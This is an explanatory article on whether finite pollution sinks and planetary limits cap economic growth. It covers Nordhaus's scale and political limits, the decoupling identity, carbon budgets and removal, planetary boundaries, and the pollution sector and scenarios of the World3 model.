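# Do pollution sinks and a finite planet limit long-run economic growth?

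## What does it mean for a finite planet to limit growth?

Economic growth is a rise over time in the value of the goods and services that an economy produces. Making them takes materials and energy from the Earth, and nearly all of this eventually goes back as waste, such as ash, sewage, scrap, carbon dioxide and warm water from power stations. Economists, ecologists and physicists have long disagreed about whether output can keep rising indefinitely on a planet of fixed size.

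People disagree partly about facts, such as how fast industry can cut its pollution, and partly because they mean different things by "growth" and "limit". Economists measure growth in money, while the planet's limits are measured in physical units such as tonnes, joules and hectares. Anyone who argues that physical limits also limit economic growth has to explain how the two are linked, and much of the dispute is about that link.

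### From running out of materials to running out of room

The older worry was about running out of supplies. Around 1800 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that a growing population would press against a limited amount of farmland. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) revived the idea, using a computer model called World3 to argue that growth in population and industry would reach its limits within a hundred years if trends did not change. The book also listed "the ecological systems of the planet which absorb wastes" among the physical necessities for growth, but the public mostly heard about mines and oil wells running dry, and the steep rise in oil prices after 1973 kept that fear alive.

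Twenty years later the worry had shifted from scarce resources to pollution. William Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, recalled a *Newsweek* cover from the early 1970s with an empty horn of plenty and a headline about the world "Running Out of Everything". By 1992 critics of growth were writing about greenhouse warming, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer.

Waste is harder for markets to handle than scarcity. When copper runs short, its owners charge more, and the higher price leads buyers to use less, engineers to find replacements and prospectors to look for new deposits. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so nobody charges a factory for using it as a dump unless a government steps in. Nordhaus, a Yale economist and an early critic of the 1972 book, granted that economists could not promise that markets would clean up pollution on their own. Governments could tax pollution or auction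 permits for it, but Nordhaus observed that legislators had shown little interest in doing so.

Nordhaus therefore distinguished two ways in which waste could stop growth. Under a *scale limit*, human activity overwhelms the Earth's capacity to tolerate waste, and the cost of reducing or recycling that waste becomes astronomical. Under a *political limit*, societies could reduce the harm at modest cost but lack the will or the skill to do it. Cheap solar panels are evidence against a scale limit on carbon dioxide but not against a political limit, because societies may still fail to adopt them.

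### Money on one side, tonnes on the other

Growth figures usually refer to gross domestic product (GDP), which the International Monetary Fund defines in *Measuring GDP* as the monetary value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. "Final" means bought by the end user. The flour in a loaf of bread isn't counted separately because the price of the loaf already includes it. Statisticians remove the effect of inflation to get real GDP.

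Real GDP is a sum of values, so it can rise even if the total weight of what an economy produces does not. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) explains in *Volume measures, time series, quarterly estimates and recording natural resources*, a guide for government statisticians, that "volume" in national accounts covers changes in quality as well as quantity. A laptop that weighs the same as last year's model but works better can add to real GDP, and so can an extra piano lesson.

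In *Sustainable Development* (2006), the ecological economist Herman Daly uses the word *throughput* for the flow of materials and energy from nature's sources, through the economy, and back to nature's sinks. A *source* is a part of nature that supplies materials or energy, such as an ore body or a forest. A *sink* is a part of nature that absorbs, stores or neutralises waste, as the ocean does when it takes up carbon dioxide. Economists often draw the economy as a circulation of money and goods. Daly objects that this is like an animal with a circulatory system but no digestive tract, which would be a perpetual motion machine. *Natural capital* is the stock of natural assets, including sinks, that yields goods and services. Sinks have limited capacity, and Peter Victor's *Limits to growth – sinks and services* (2019) describes them as overflowing when people dump waste faster than the biosphere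 can absorb it.

GDP does not record the state of this capital. When a country fells a forest, GDP includes the timber but subtracts nothing for the lost trees. Under the 2025 revision of the international accounting rules, the OECD expects statistical offices to also publish the growth of net domestic product, which deducts the depletion of natural resources. The OECD guide works through accounts for minerals and fuels, timber, fish and renewable energy, which are all sources. Mexico's statistics institute also deducts the costs of water pollution, solid waste and air emissions, in effect charging for using up sinks.

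### The arithmetic of doubling

Growth at a constant percentage is exponential because each year's increase is a fixed share of a growing total. Meadows and colleagues estimate the doubling time in years as about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News (*IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years and grows about 19-fold in one century and 370-fold in two.

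Suppose for the moment that waste rises in step with output, and that a sink can take only so much a year. Let Y₀ be output today and K the output at which the sink is full. Growth at a rate g reaches K after

T = ln(K/Y₀) / ln(1 + g) years.

Doubling the capacity K adds ln 2 / ln(1 + g) to T, however large K already is. This is one doubling time, or about 23 years at 3% growth.

The physicist Albert Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, illustrated how quickly exponential growth uses up new resources with bacteria that divide once a minute and fill their bottle at noon. If they find three more bottles at 11:59, when the first is half full, all four are full at 12:02. Meadows and colleagues found much the same pattern for chromium. Known reserves in 1972 would have lasted 420 years at constant use, but only 95 years with use growing at 2.6% a year. At that growth rate,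 five times the reserves would have lasted 154 years.

A one-off halving of the waste per dollar of output has the same effect as doubling the sink, so at 3% growth it postpones the limit by about 23 years. But if waste per dollar falls by about 3% every year while output grows by 3%, total waste stops rising, and the economy gets no closer to the limit for as long as the improvement continues.

### Emissions, output and intensity

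One line of algebra covers all of these cases. Let E be emissions of some pollutant, Y output, and a the *emissions intensity*, meaning emissions per unit of output. Then

E = aY.

This is true by definition, since a is simply E divided by Y. For small changes the growth rates add up:

growth of E ≈ growth of a + growth of Y.

Brock and Taylor (2004), in *Economic Growth and the Environment*, split the identity further by industry. Intensity can fall because industries adopt cleaner methods (the technique effect) or because spending shifts towards industries that were already cleaner (the composition effect). Growth of Y raises pollution (the scale effect).

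The identity also gives "decoupling" an exact meaning. *Relative decoupling* means that emissions grow more slowly than output. *Absolute decoupling* means that emissions fall while output grows, which requires intensity to fall faster than output rises. The Norwegian climate research institute CICERO uses the example of an intensity that falls by a steady 2% a year. With GDP growing at 3%, emissions still rise by about 1% a year. With GDP growing at 1%, they fall by about 1%, even though intensity is falling at the same rate. China's emissions may peak in this way, according to Energi og Klima's *Can we decouple out of the climate crisis?*, because slower economic growth could bring them down even if the country's rate of relative decoupling stays the same.

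Countries with 46.3% of world GDP had achieved absolute decoupling of their emissions over 2015–2023, according to *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), a report by the British climate think tank ECIU. To halve world emissions in 25 years while output grows at 3% a year, emissions per dollar of output would have to fall by about 5.8% a year, because total emissions must fall by about 2.8% a year and the decline must also offset the 3% growth. (Compounding once a year instead of continuously gives 5.6%.) Output would slightly more than double over the 25 years, so emissions per dollar would have to end at about a quarter of today's level.

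### Four claims that people confuse

The phrase "limits to growth" can mean at least four things: that throughput has a ceiling, that GDP has a ceiling, that environmental damage will slow or reverse growth, or that growth should stop. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can consistently accept some and reject others.

The least controversial limit is the ceiling on throughput, the use of energy and materials. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) argues in kilograms, joules and watts that throughput cannot keep growing exponentially over the long term. Economists can accept this and still think that economic growth can continue. Brock and Taylor include a ceiling on emissions in their own theory, a level B above which human life could not exist.

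Suppose each dollar of GDP requires an amount a of emissions or materials, and the total cannot exceed B. Then GDP, Y, cannot exceed B/a. This caps GDP permanently only if a cannot fall below some minimum above zero. If a can keep falling towards zero, GDP can grow without limit under the same B.

Nordhaus worked out what happens when a does not fall at all. Take a pollutant that accumulates, a catastrophic threshold C for the accumulated amount, and natural processes that remove a fraction δ of it each year. Once the pollutant stands at the threshold, emissions can at most match removal, so the highest sustainable output is

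Y = δC/a.

For illustration, Nordhaus set the threshold at a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air, or about 600 billion tonnes of extra carbon. If carbon stays in the air for about 120 years on average, nature removes 5 billion tonnes of that extra carbon a year. On Nordhaus's figures, only two-thirds of emissions stayed in the air, so the world could emit 7.5 billion tonnes a year, a quarter more than it did at the time. If emissions per unit of output, a, are fixed, world output could then rise by at most a quarter. Nordhaus stressed that nobody had shown the assumptions to be realistic, and the limit on output depends mostly on the assumption that a is fixed. If a instead falls by 2% a year, the highest sustainable output rises by about 2% a year.

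Brock and Taylor argue that pollution intensity has a floor. All production takes work, work takes energy, and some of that energy is always wasted, so every activity pollutes at least a little. If that is right, a shift from steel to services can only delay the limit. They call this argument "a statement of belief and not a rigorous proof". *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025) concludes that the global economy cannot grow continuously because the flow of sunlight and the stock of materials are finite. That seems too quick. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for a given physical task, such as lifting a tonne of water by ten metres. It does not by itself set a minimum for a dollar of output, because that also depends on what people are willing to pay for.

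Daly has better reasons for expecting a floor. He argues in *Economics for a Full World* (2015) that a dollar's worth of petrol is a physical quantity, that service industries buy physical inputs from the rest of the economy, and that people without enough food have no interest in a million recipes on the internet. Economists who disagree reply that people can replace scarce inputs with abundant ones. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do so. Nordhaus thought that theory could not settle the question and called it an empirical one.

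The claim about damage is a forecast, and it does not depend on whether GDP has a ceiling. Brock and Taylor describe two routes. Pollution may force a society to spend so much on cleaning up that investment pays less and growth slows, or it may damage an ecosystem so badly that the ecosystem becomes permanently less productive. Either could happen without a ceiling on GDP, and a ceiling might exist but be so far above present output that it makes no difference for centuries. Nordhaus's political limit also concerns damage, which in his case occurs even though the remedy was affordable.

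The claim that growth ought to stop is a judgement about what is worth having. Daly calls growth "uneconomic" once the harm from extra pollution, depletion and lost ecosystem services outweighs the benefit of the extra goods, and a rich country could reach that point long before any physical ceiling. Daly thinks growth in poor countries, where output is largely food, clothing and shelter, very likely still does more good than harm. A physical limit alone cannot settle whether growth ought to stop, though some authors write as if it could. *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (2026) recommends a deliberate reduction in throughput and describes this as "not primarily a moral or economic claim, but a physical one". Physics may well show that the flows of energy and materials have to come down, but preferring a planned descent to a collapse is still a value judgement,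 even if hardly anybody would dispute it. People disagree a great deal about how much income to give up along the way, and whose.

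## How do pollution sinks work, and how full are they?

Some sinks destroy waste and others only store it. Bacteria in a river, for example, destroy sewage by eating it, which uses up oxygen in the water. They can do this indefinitely as long as the air replaces the oxygen. If a town pours in too much sewage, the oxygen runs out, slower bacteria that live without it take over, and the river cleans up less than before.

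After people burn fossil carbon, it moves between the air, the ocean, and plants and soils, and takes many thousands of years to return to rock. Carbon dioxide is therefore a *stock pollutant*, meaning that it persists and its harm depends on the accumulated amount, not only on this year's emissions. A river can break down a certain amount of waste each year, so an economy can pollute it at a constant rate within that limit indefinitely. For carbon, the limit is closer to a total, which any constant rate of emissions eventually uses up.

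### Where the carbon goes

Seawater absorbs carbon dioxide when the partial pressure of the gas is higher in the air than in the surface water. The dissolved gas reacts with carbonate ions to form bicarbonate, which lets the water absorb more. But each tonne absorbed leaves less carbonate to react with the next. At present, a 10% rise in the carbon dioxide in the air raises the dissolved carbon in surface water by only about 1%. The deep ocean can hold far more carbon, but it takes centuries to mix with the surface. Warming slows uptake further because warm water holds less gas.

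On land, extra carbon dioxide speeds up photosynthesis, and plants store some of the carbon in wood and soil. The amount stored grows only while new growth outpaces decay, and decay catches up as dead wood and leaves accumulate. Shortages of nitrogen or phosphorus can limit plant growth, and heat, drought and fire return carbon to the air.

Both sinks respond mainly to the extra carbon dioxide already in the air, and only indirectly to this year's emissions. If people halved emissions tomorrow, the sinks would at first absorb nearly all of the remainder, and the concentration would stop rising. But as the surface ocean and the forests adjusted to the concentration in the air, they would absorb less, and emissions would have to fall further to hold it steady.

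Pierre Friedlingstein, a climate modeller at the University of Exeter, leads a yearly count of where carbon dioxide emissions go. In a summary of the newest edition, Friedlingstein (2026) estimated that the ocean absorbed 11.1 billion tonnes a year over 2016–2025, or 27% of emissions, and the land absorbed 9.2 billion tonnes, or 22%. About 48% stayed in the air, according to Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*. The remaining 3% is a mismatch in the estimates, because scientists have either overestimated emissions or underestimated uptake.

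The share of carbon dioxide emissions that stays in the air varies widely from year to year. Friedlingstein and colleagues' *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026) estimates that 42.8 billion tonnes were emitted in 2025, of which about 16 billion, or 38%, stayed in the air. In 2024 the air gained about 29 billion tonnes, roughly 69% of the 42.4 billion emitted that year according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). The main cause of the difference was El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that brings drought to many tropical forests.

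### Are the sinks weakening?

The land sink absorbed a record amount of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), but scientists expect this year's strong El Niño to weaken it in 2027. Friedlingstein describes a longer stagnation, with the land sink roughly flat since 2000 and the ocean sink since 2016. Both should have grown, because the carbon dioxide in the air kept rising.

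Friedlingstein and colleagues used models to estimate how large the sinks would have been without climate change and natural variability. For 2016–2025, the land sink was 19% smaller than that estimate and the ocean sink 8% smaller, a combined loss of about 3 billion tonnes of uptake a year, or 7% of emissions. According to UC Davis' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025), a related paper in *Nature* attributed 8% of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1960, roughly 9 of nearly 110 parts per million, to sinks that climate change had weakened.

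So warming has weakened the sinks noticeably, but emissions still account for most of the rise. These estimates may be too optimistic. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* reports low agreement between methods on the size of the land sink, and a discrepancy in both the average size of the ocean sink and its trend. According to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026), scientists working on the Planetary Health Check, an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), also ask whether the models overestimate how well the land sink will hold up.

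Carbon dioxide is now building up in the air by about 2.6 parts per million a year, about 30% faster than in the 2000s, according to IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing for policymakers. The faster buildup is weak evidence about the sinks because emissions have also risen.

### Why warming follows the total

Warming from carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted, partly because two opposing effects happen to roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps less additional heat than the one before, because the gas already absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best. But as the sinks fill, a larger share of each tonne emitted stays in the air.

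A similar cancellation occurs once emissions stop. The ocean and land keep drawing carbon dioxide out of the air, which cools the planet, but the ocean also absorbs less and less heat, which warms the surface. Climate scientists call the net warming or cooling the *zero emissions commitment*. The best estimates are close to zero, give or take a few tenths of a degree.

If T is the warming from carbon dioxide, E is yearly net emissions and κ (kappa) is the warming per tonne, then

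yearly rise in T = κE.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a middle estimate for κ of 0.45°C per thousand billion tonnes, which gives about 0.19°C of warming per decade at today's emissions. It estimates total human-caused warming at 0.27°C per decade. Other gases and the decline in sunlight-reflecting pollution account for the difference.

In this equation, T stops rising only when E is zero, so net carbon dioxide emissions have to fall to about zero, not just stabilise. Methane, by contrast, breaks down in the air within about a decade, so steady methane emissions lead to a roughly steady concentration.

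If the ceiling is on temperature and warming depends on total emissions over time, the world could not keep emitting at any constant rate above zero for ever. If emissions per unit of output stayed fixed, the highest output it could sustain for ever would be zero. This limit on growth is stricter than the one in William Nordhaus's 1992 calculation, in which the world could emit a certain amount each year for ever.

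### How much room is left

A *carbon budget* is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit for a given chance of staying below a given level of warming. To find the budget for 1.5°C, Forster and colleagues start from human-caused warming of 1.24°C, the average for 2016–2025, and allow 0.10°C for future warming from other pollutants. That leaves 0.16°C. Each thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes 0.45°C of warming, so people could emit about 360 billion tonnes from the middle of that decade. Forster and colleagues subtract the 213 billion tonnes that people emitted in the decade's second half and another 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. After rounding, 130 billion tonnes were left at the start of 2026.

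*Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (Friedlingstein et al., Global Carbon Project, 2026) puts the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes of CO2. The effect of other pollutants could raise or lower that budget by about 200 billion tonnes. The paper projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026 to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because the Iran conflict has reduced oil use. Forest clearing and peat fires bring total emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

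The air can physically hold far more carbon dioxide than it does now, so how full the sink is depends on how much warming people are willing to accept. The IPCC, the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change, put emissions from 1850 to 2019 at about 2,390 billion tonnes, and people have emitted about 250 billion more since. They can emit another 1,050 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of staying below 2°C, which makes the sink about 72% full. For 1.5°C it is about 95% full.

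### Fitting endless growth into a fixed budget

A fixed budget does not by itself rule out endless growth in output, because an infinite series of shrinking emissions can have a finite sum. Suppose emissions start at E₀ a year and fall at a constant rate r. After t years they are E₀e^(−rt), and all future emissions add up to

∫₀^∞ E₀e^(−rt) dt = E₀/r.

If annual emissions start at E₀ and fall continuously at a constant rate r, they add up to E₀/r over all time. This total fits within a budget B if r is at least E₀/B. With initial emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year and a budget of 800 billion tonnes, r must be at least 5% a year.

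If output grows at a rate g, intensity must fall at g + r. Output can grow forever within a fixed budget if intensity falls at least E₀/B faster than output grows. At 3% growth, intensity must fall by 8% a year in this example.

The table applies the condition to Forster and colleagues' estimates of the budgets from the start of 2026, using emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes a year. The chances reflect only the uncertainty about how much warming each tonne causes. The rates are continuous, so a rate of 5% means a fall of 4.9% from one year to the next, and 33% means a fall of 28%.

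| Warming limit | Chance of staying below it | Budget (billion tonnes) | Yearly fall in emissions | Yearly fall in intensity at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 50% | 130 | 33% | 36% |
| 1.7°C | 50% | 500 | 8.7% | 11.7% |
| 2°C | 50% | 1,050 | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| 2°C | 67% | 860 | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| 2°C | 83% | 690 | 6.3% | 9.3% |

The world is not close to any of these rates. Total emissions still grew by an average of 0.3% a year over 2016–2025, down from 1.7% a year in the previous decade, according to Carbon Brief.

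The longer emissions cuts are delayed, the faster they must be. Ten more years at 40 billion tonnes a year would use up half of an 800-billion-tonne budget and double the required rate of decline, from 5% to 10% a year. Twenty years would use up the whole budget.

Emissions could also fall in a straight line. Total emissions would then be half of E₀ times the number of years until they reach zero, so 800 billion tonnes would allow 40 years. Emissions would fall more slowly at first than on the exponential path, but after they reached zero, the activities that are hardest to decarbonise could not keep emitting a small amount.

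### What if intensity has a floor?

On the exponential path, with output growing 3% a year and emissions intensity falling 8% a year, each dollar of output after a century can cause only about one three-thousandth of the emissions it causes today. If intensity cannot fall below some level a_min above zero, the path eventually becomes impossible to follow, because emissions are at least a_min times output every year and cumulative emissions grow without limit.

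Suppose the floor is 5% of today's intensity. With output growing at 3%, intensity reaches the floor after about 37 years. By then output has tripled, emissions are about 6 billion tonnes a year, and 123 billion of the original 800 billion tonnes remain. Emissions then rise again with output and use up the rest in about 16 years.

Stopping growth at the start would delay the problem but not remove it. With the same fall in intensity and constant output, emissions would settle at 2 billion tonnes a year and the budget would last about 200 years instead of 53. People might well find a technical solution in that much extra time. But if a floor on emissions intensity makes endless growth impossible, it also makes constant output impossible to sustain forever, unless people remove carbon from the air.

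No physical law requires a dollar of output to release carbon dioxide. Brock and Taylor's argument for a floor starts from the energy that all work wastes, but wind turbines and solar panels supply energy without burning carbon. Some processes are harder to change. Cement makers heat limestone, which gives off carbon dioxide whatever the source of the heat, and long-distance aircraft need a fuel as light as kerosene. These are reasons to expect small emissions to remain for a long time, but they don't show that those emissions must grow in proportion to GDP.

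### Enlarging the sink

People can add to nature's sinks by planting forests, or by capturing carbon dioxide from the air and pumping it underground. If they remove R tonnes a year, then under a floor a_min the highest output that keeps net emissions at zero is

Y = R/a_min.

If emissions intensity can't fall below 5% of today's level, producing today's output would emit at least 2 billion tonnes a year. Removing 10 billion tonnes a year would offset the emissions from five times today's output at that intensity, a level the economy would reach in 54 years at 3% growth. Doubling the removal would allow another 23 years of growth at that rate.

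Removal on that scale does not exist. New forests took up about 2.2 billion tonnes a year over the past decade, but this offsets only around half of the emissions from permanent deforestation, according to the Global Carbon Project. Friedlingstein's count already includes this uptake in land-use emissions, so it doesn't add to the budget. Forests also stop storing more carbon once they mature, and they can burn. All other methods removed 0.002 billion tonnes in 2025, less than half an hour of fossil emissions. They would have to grow about 3,000-fold to offset the 6 billion tonnes a year in the example.

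Underground storage is also limited. *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage* (Gidden et al., *Nature*, 2025) maps sedimentary basins, the layered rock formations that hold most oil and gas, and excludes places where storage would be risky, for example because of earthquakes or nearby towns. It estimates that the remaining areas could hold about 1,460 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a range of 1,290 to 2,710. Earlier estimates of technical capacity were about ten times larger.

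Using all of that space to store carbon dioxide taken out of the air could lower the global temperature by about 0.7°C, according to Gidden and colleagues. This roughly matches 1,460 billion tonnes multiplied by Forster and colleagues' value for κ. But power stations and factories that capture their own emissions need the same space, and at 10 billion tonnes a year it would last 146 years. The storage estimate depends on how much risk people will accept, so it could rise if companies show they can store carbon safely in places the study ruled out. But storage in sedimentary basins is finite, so it can only postpone the limit if emissions never reach zero.

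Removal may also be less effective at undoing a large excess. Forster and colleagues treat a tonne removed as cancelling a tonne emitted, which they consider reasonable if the world goes only slightly over its budget. In some of the models they cite, this equivalence holds less well for larger amounts.

### Nine boundaries

Carbon is one of several wastes that strain the planet. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed *planetary boundaries*, which are safe limits for nine Earth-system processes. For each process they chose something measurable, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. They used the Holocene as a baseline, the roughly 11,700 years of fairly stable climate in which people developed farming and cities. They then estimated the range in which serious disruption becomes likely and placed the boundary at the cautious end. For carbon dioxide they chose 350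 parts per million, and the average for 2026 will be about 428.

PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) finds that seven of the nine planetary boundaries have been crossed, the same number as in 2025. The seven are climate change, the loss of living nature, land use, fresh water, flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, ocean acidification, and *novel entities*, which include synthetic chemicals and plastics. We Don't Have Time, a climate media platform, reports that all seven are further past their limits than in any earlier assessment. The other two, the ozone layer and aerosols (fine particles in the air), are the only ones to have improved over the past decade.

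Nitrogen pollution comes largely from fertiliser, which manufacturers can make in almost any quantity using nitrogen from the air. Crops take up less than half of what farmers apply. Soil bacteria turn some of the rest back into harmless nitrogen gas, but much of it washes into rivers and coastal seas, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen when they rot. In a 2023 assessment, Katherine Richardson and colleagues set the boundary at 62 million tonnes of newly fixed nitrogen a year and estimated the actual amount at about 190 million. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, places nitrogen and phosphorus flows in the high-risk zone.

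Ocean acidification is a side effect of the carbon sink. The reaction that lets seawater absorb carbon dioxide makes the water more acidic and uses up the carbonate that corals and shellfish need to build their skeletons and shells. PIK's scientists first counted the planetary boundary for ocean acidification as crossed in 2025, and Sangomla puts it in the zone of increasing risk.

A stock pollutant can decline, as the gases that thin the ozone layer have. These industrial gases were used in refrigerators and spray cans, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere slowly destroys them, so the stock began to shrink once emissions dropped. The layer's recovery will take until the middle of this century or later because some of the gases last for decades. Old equipment still leaks, and Forster and colleagues note that the fall in emissions has stalled over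 the past ten years.

### Do the boundaries limit GDP?

Critics object to treating nine very different problems as the same sort of threshold. In *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* (2012), Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist argued that six of the nine have no known global tipping point. They wrote it for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours technological solutions. Land use, freshwater use and nitrogen pollution, for instance, do most of their damage locally. Too much fertiliser in the Mississippi basin harms the Gulf of Mexico, while many African farms would grow more food if they had more of it. José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm made a similar objection about biodiversity in 2018. They found no evidence of a global threshold for species loss, and worried that a "safe" limit might suggest that smaller losses do no harm.

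Rockström and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2009 that several of the processes have no known global threshold. They meant the boundaries to mark levels beyond which risk rises, with a margin for ignorance. This is a reasonable way to use uncertain science, but it makes each boundary depend partly on how much risk they thought people should take. There may still be risk within a boundary, and crossing one does not show that a collapse is near.

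Even a perfectly known boundary would not limit GDP by itself. It sets B in Y ≤ B/a, but GDP can keep growing if a, the pollution per dollar of output, keeps falling. World output has more than doubled since 1987 while emissions of ozone-destroying gases have fallen steeply. The estimate by Richardson and colleagues implies that new nitrogen has to fall by about two-thirds. Farmers can achieve part of this by wasting less, but protein contains nitrogen, so the amount per person cannot fall to zero. This physical minimum applies to each person's food, not to each dollar of income.

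## How did The Limits to Growth model the end of growth?

When pollution sinks are limited, output could level off gently below the limit, or it could rise past the limit and then crash. *Overshoot* is growth past the level that sources and sinks can support. It can happen because sources and sinks respond with a delay.

In 1970 Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), showed a computer model of overshoot to the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials. The club then sponsored an MIT team under Dennis Meadows to build a more detailed version, called World3. *The Limits to Growth*, with Donella Meadows as first author, described the model's behaviour to the public in 1972.

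### Two loops that grow and five that check them

World3 models the world without dividing it into countries. It has five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, nonrenewable resources and persistent pollution. Each sector contains *stocks*, such as the number of people or the amount of machinery, and the computer calculates the flows into and out of each stock step by step from 1900 to 2100.

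In a *reinforcing loop*, a larger stock increases its own inflow. Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026) identify two reinforcing loops at the core of World3 in *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*. More people have more children, and more factories produce more of the equipment needed to build factories. Five *balancing loops* counteract this growth through deaths, wear and tear on capital, soil erosion, damage from pollution, and the depletion of resources.

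The capital loop shows how growth ends. Let s be the share of industrial output that goes into new industrial capital, f the share of capital tied up in extracting resources, v the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, and L the average lifetime of capital. Then, roughly,

growth rate of capital = s(1 − f)/v − 1/L.

World3 assumes that industry needs 3 units of capital to produce 1 unit of output a year, and that capital lasts 14 years on average. If industry reinvests, say, 35% of its output and extraction ties up 5% of capital, capital grows by about 3.9% a year. Extraction's share stays at 5% while at least 60% of the original resources remain. As miners turn to poorer ores, it rises to 20% when 40% remain and to 50% when 30% remain. At that 35% reinvestment rate, growth stops when extraction's share reaches 39%, with about a third of the resources still in the ground. After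 that, capital wears out faster than industry replaces it.

Pollution can instead stop growth by lowering s. It damages farmland, and in World3 a food shortage shifts output from industry to farming. In the same example, capital stops growing once s drops below 23%, even if resources are plentiful.

### The pollution sector step by step

World3 represents pollution as a single stock of long-lived substances that spread around the world, such as lead, mercury, asbestos, stable pesticides and radioactive isotopes. It measures this stock as a multiple of its 1970 level. Industry generates pollution in proportion to the resources it uses, and farming in proportion to the fertiliser, pesticide and other inputs applied to the land.

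In the version of World3 published by the software company Wolfram, pollution takes an average of 20 years to reach the place where it does damage. If industry grows at 4% a year, then by the time one year's pollution starts to do harm, factories are releasing more than twice as much each year.

As an example, Meadows and colleagues simulated how the pesticide DDT moves through air, soil, plankton and fish, assuming that farmers gradually stopped using it between 1970 and 2000. In the simulation, the amount of DDT in fish kept rising for 11 years and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995. If governments wait for visible harm before they act, the harm will get worse for years afterwards.

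Natural processes then break the pollution down, which the model calls assimilation. At the 1970 level, half of the stock disappears in 1.5 years, according to Wolfram. The half-life lengthens as the stock grows. If P is the stock as a multiple of its 1970 level, the half-life in years is

h = 1.5 × [1 + 0.04(P − 1)],

and the amount removed each year is about 0.7P/h. Removal therefore rises with the stock but levels off at about 25 times the 1970 rate. If pollution arrives faster than that, the stock grows for as long as it keeps doing so.

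Below that ceiling, a steady flow of pollution leads to a steady stock, which is true of sewage in a river but not of carbon dioxide. World3 does not model the climate.

In the last step, pollution harms people and land. The team had hardly any global data on how pollution affects life expectancy, so they tried several possible curves. In the one they chose, pollution at ten times the 1970 level has almost no effect on lifespan, while pollution at a hundred times that level has a very large effect. But at the tenfold level, soils already lose about 10% of their fertility each year, so food production can fail long before pollution poisons many people directly.

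### What the team knew about sinks

Meadows and colleagues made four points about pollution. Nearly every pollutant that scientists had tracked over time was growing exponentially. Delays made it easy to underestimate the controls needed. Many pollutants spread around the world and do harm far from where people release them. Finally, they had "almost no knowledge" of where the upper limits on pollution might be. They estimated that if 7 billion people lived like Americans of the time, total pollution would be at least ten times as high, and said they had no idea whether natural systems could bear it.

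*The Limits to Growth* forecast carbon dioxide fairly well. It reported a calculation that the air would contain 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. The book also noted that about half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stayed in the air. It expressed hope that nuclear power would stop the rise before it measurably affected the climate, but warned that energy use would still release heat.

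For minerals they could at least start from known reserves. If reserves would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, they will actually last

T = ln(rs + 1)/r years.

This formula cut chromium's 420 years to 95, or to 154 with five times the reserves. Even if industry had recycled all its chromium from 1970 on, demand would have exceeded the total stock after 235 years. For copper, the formula gave 21 years, or 48 with five times the reserves. Both dates have passed, and mines produce far more copper than in 1970.

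The team knew that the formula leaves out prices. William Behrens, one of its members, built a separate model of chromium in which costs rise as ores get poorer, mining technology improves, and buyers switch to other metals. In his model, chromium use grows and then falls to zero after 125 years, by which time substitutes have taken over 60% of the original uses. Doubling the reserves adds only 20 years. World3, by contrast, treats all minerals and fuels as a single resource with no substitute.

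### The main scenarios

The team began with a *standard run*, which assumes that the world continues to work as it did between 1900 and 1970. Resources are still at 95% of their 1900 level in 1970 and then fall quickly. Industry collapses first. Population keeps growing for a while because so many people are young, and then falls as food and medical care run short.

The team then removed one limit after another, with the new technologies starting in 1975. The table shows what happened in each run.

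| Assumptions | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Industry collapses as resources run down |
| Twice the resources | Pollution overwhelms the sink, and death rates rise abruptly |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new materials to a quarter | Pollution again, with a sharper fall in population |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Farmland runs out and food runs short |
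| The same, with farm yields doubled | Industry grows until pollution causes a crisis after all |
| Recycling, pollution control and perfect birth control, but no extra yields | A food crisis, 10 to 20 years later than without birth control |
| All of these technologies together | Soil erosion, depletion and pollution end growth before 2100 |
| Standard run, with population constant from 1975 | Industry still collapses as resources run down |
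| Constant population and capital, with new technologies and priorities | No collapse by 2100 |

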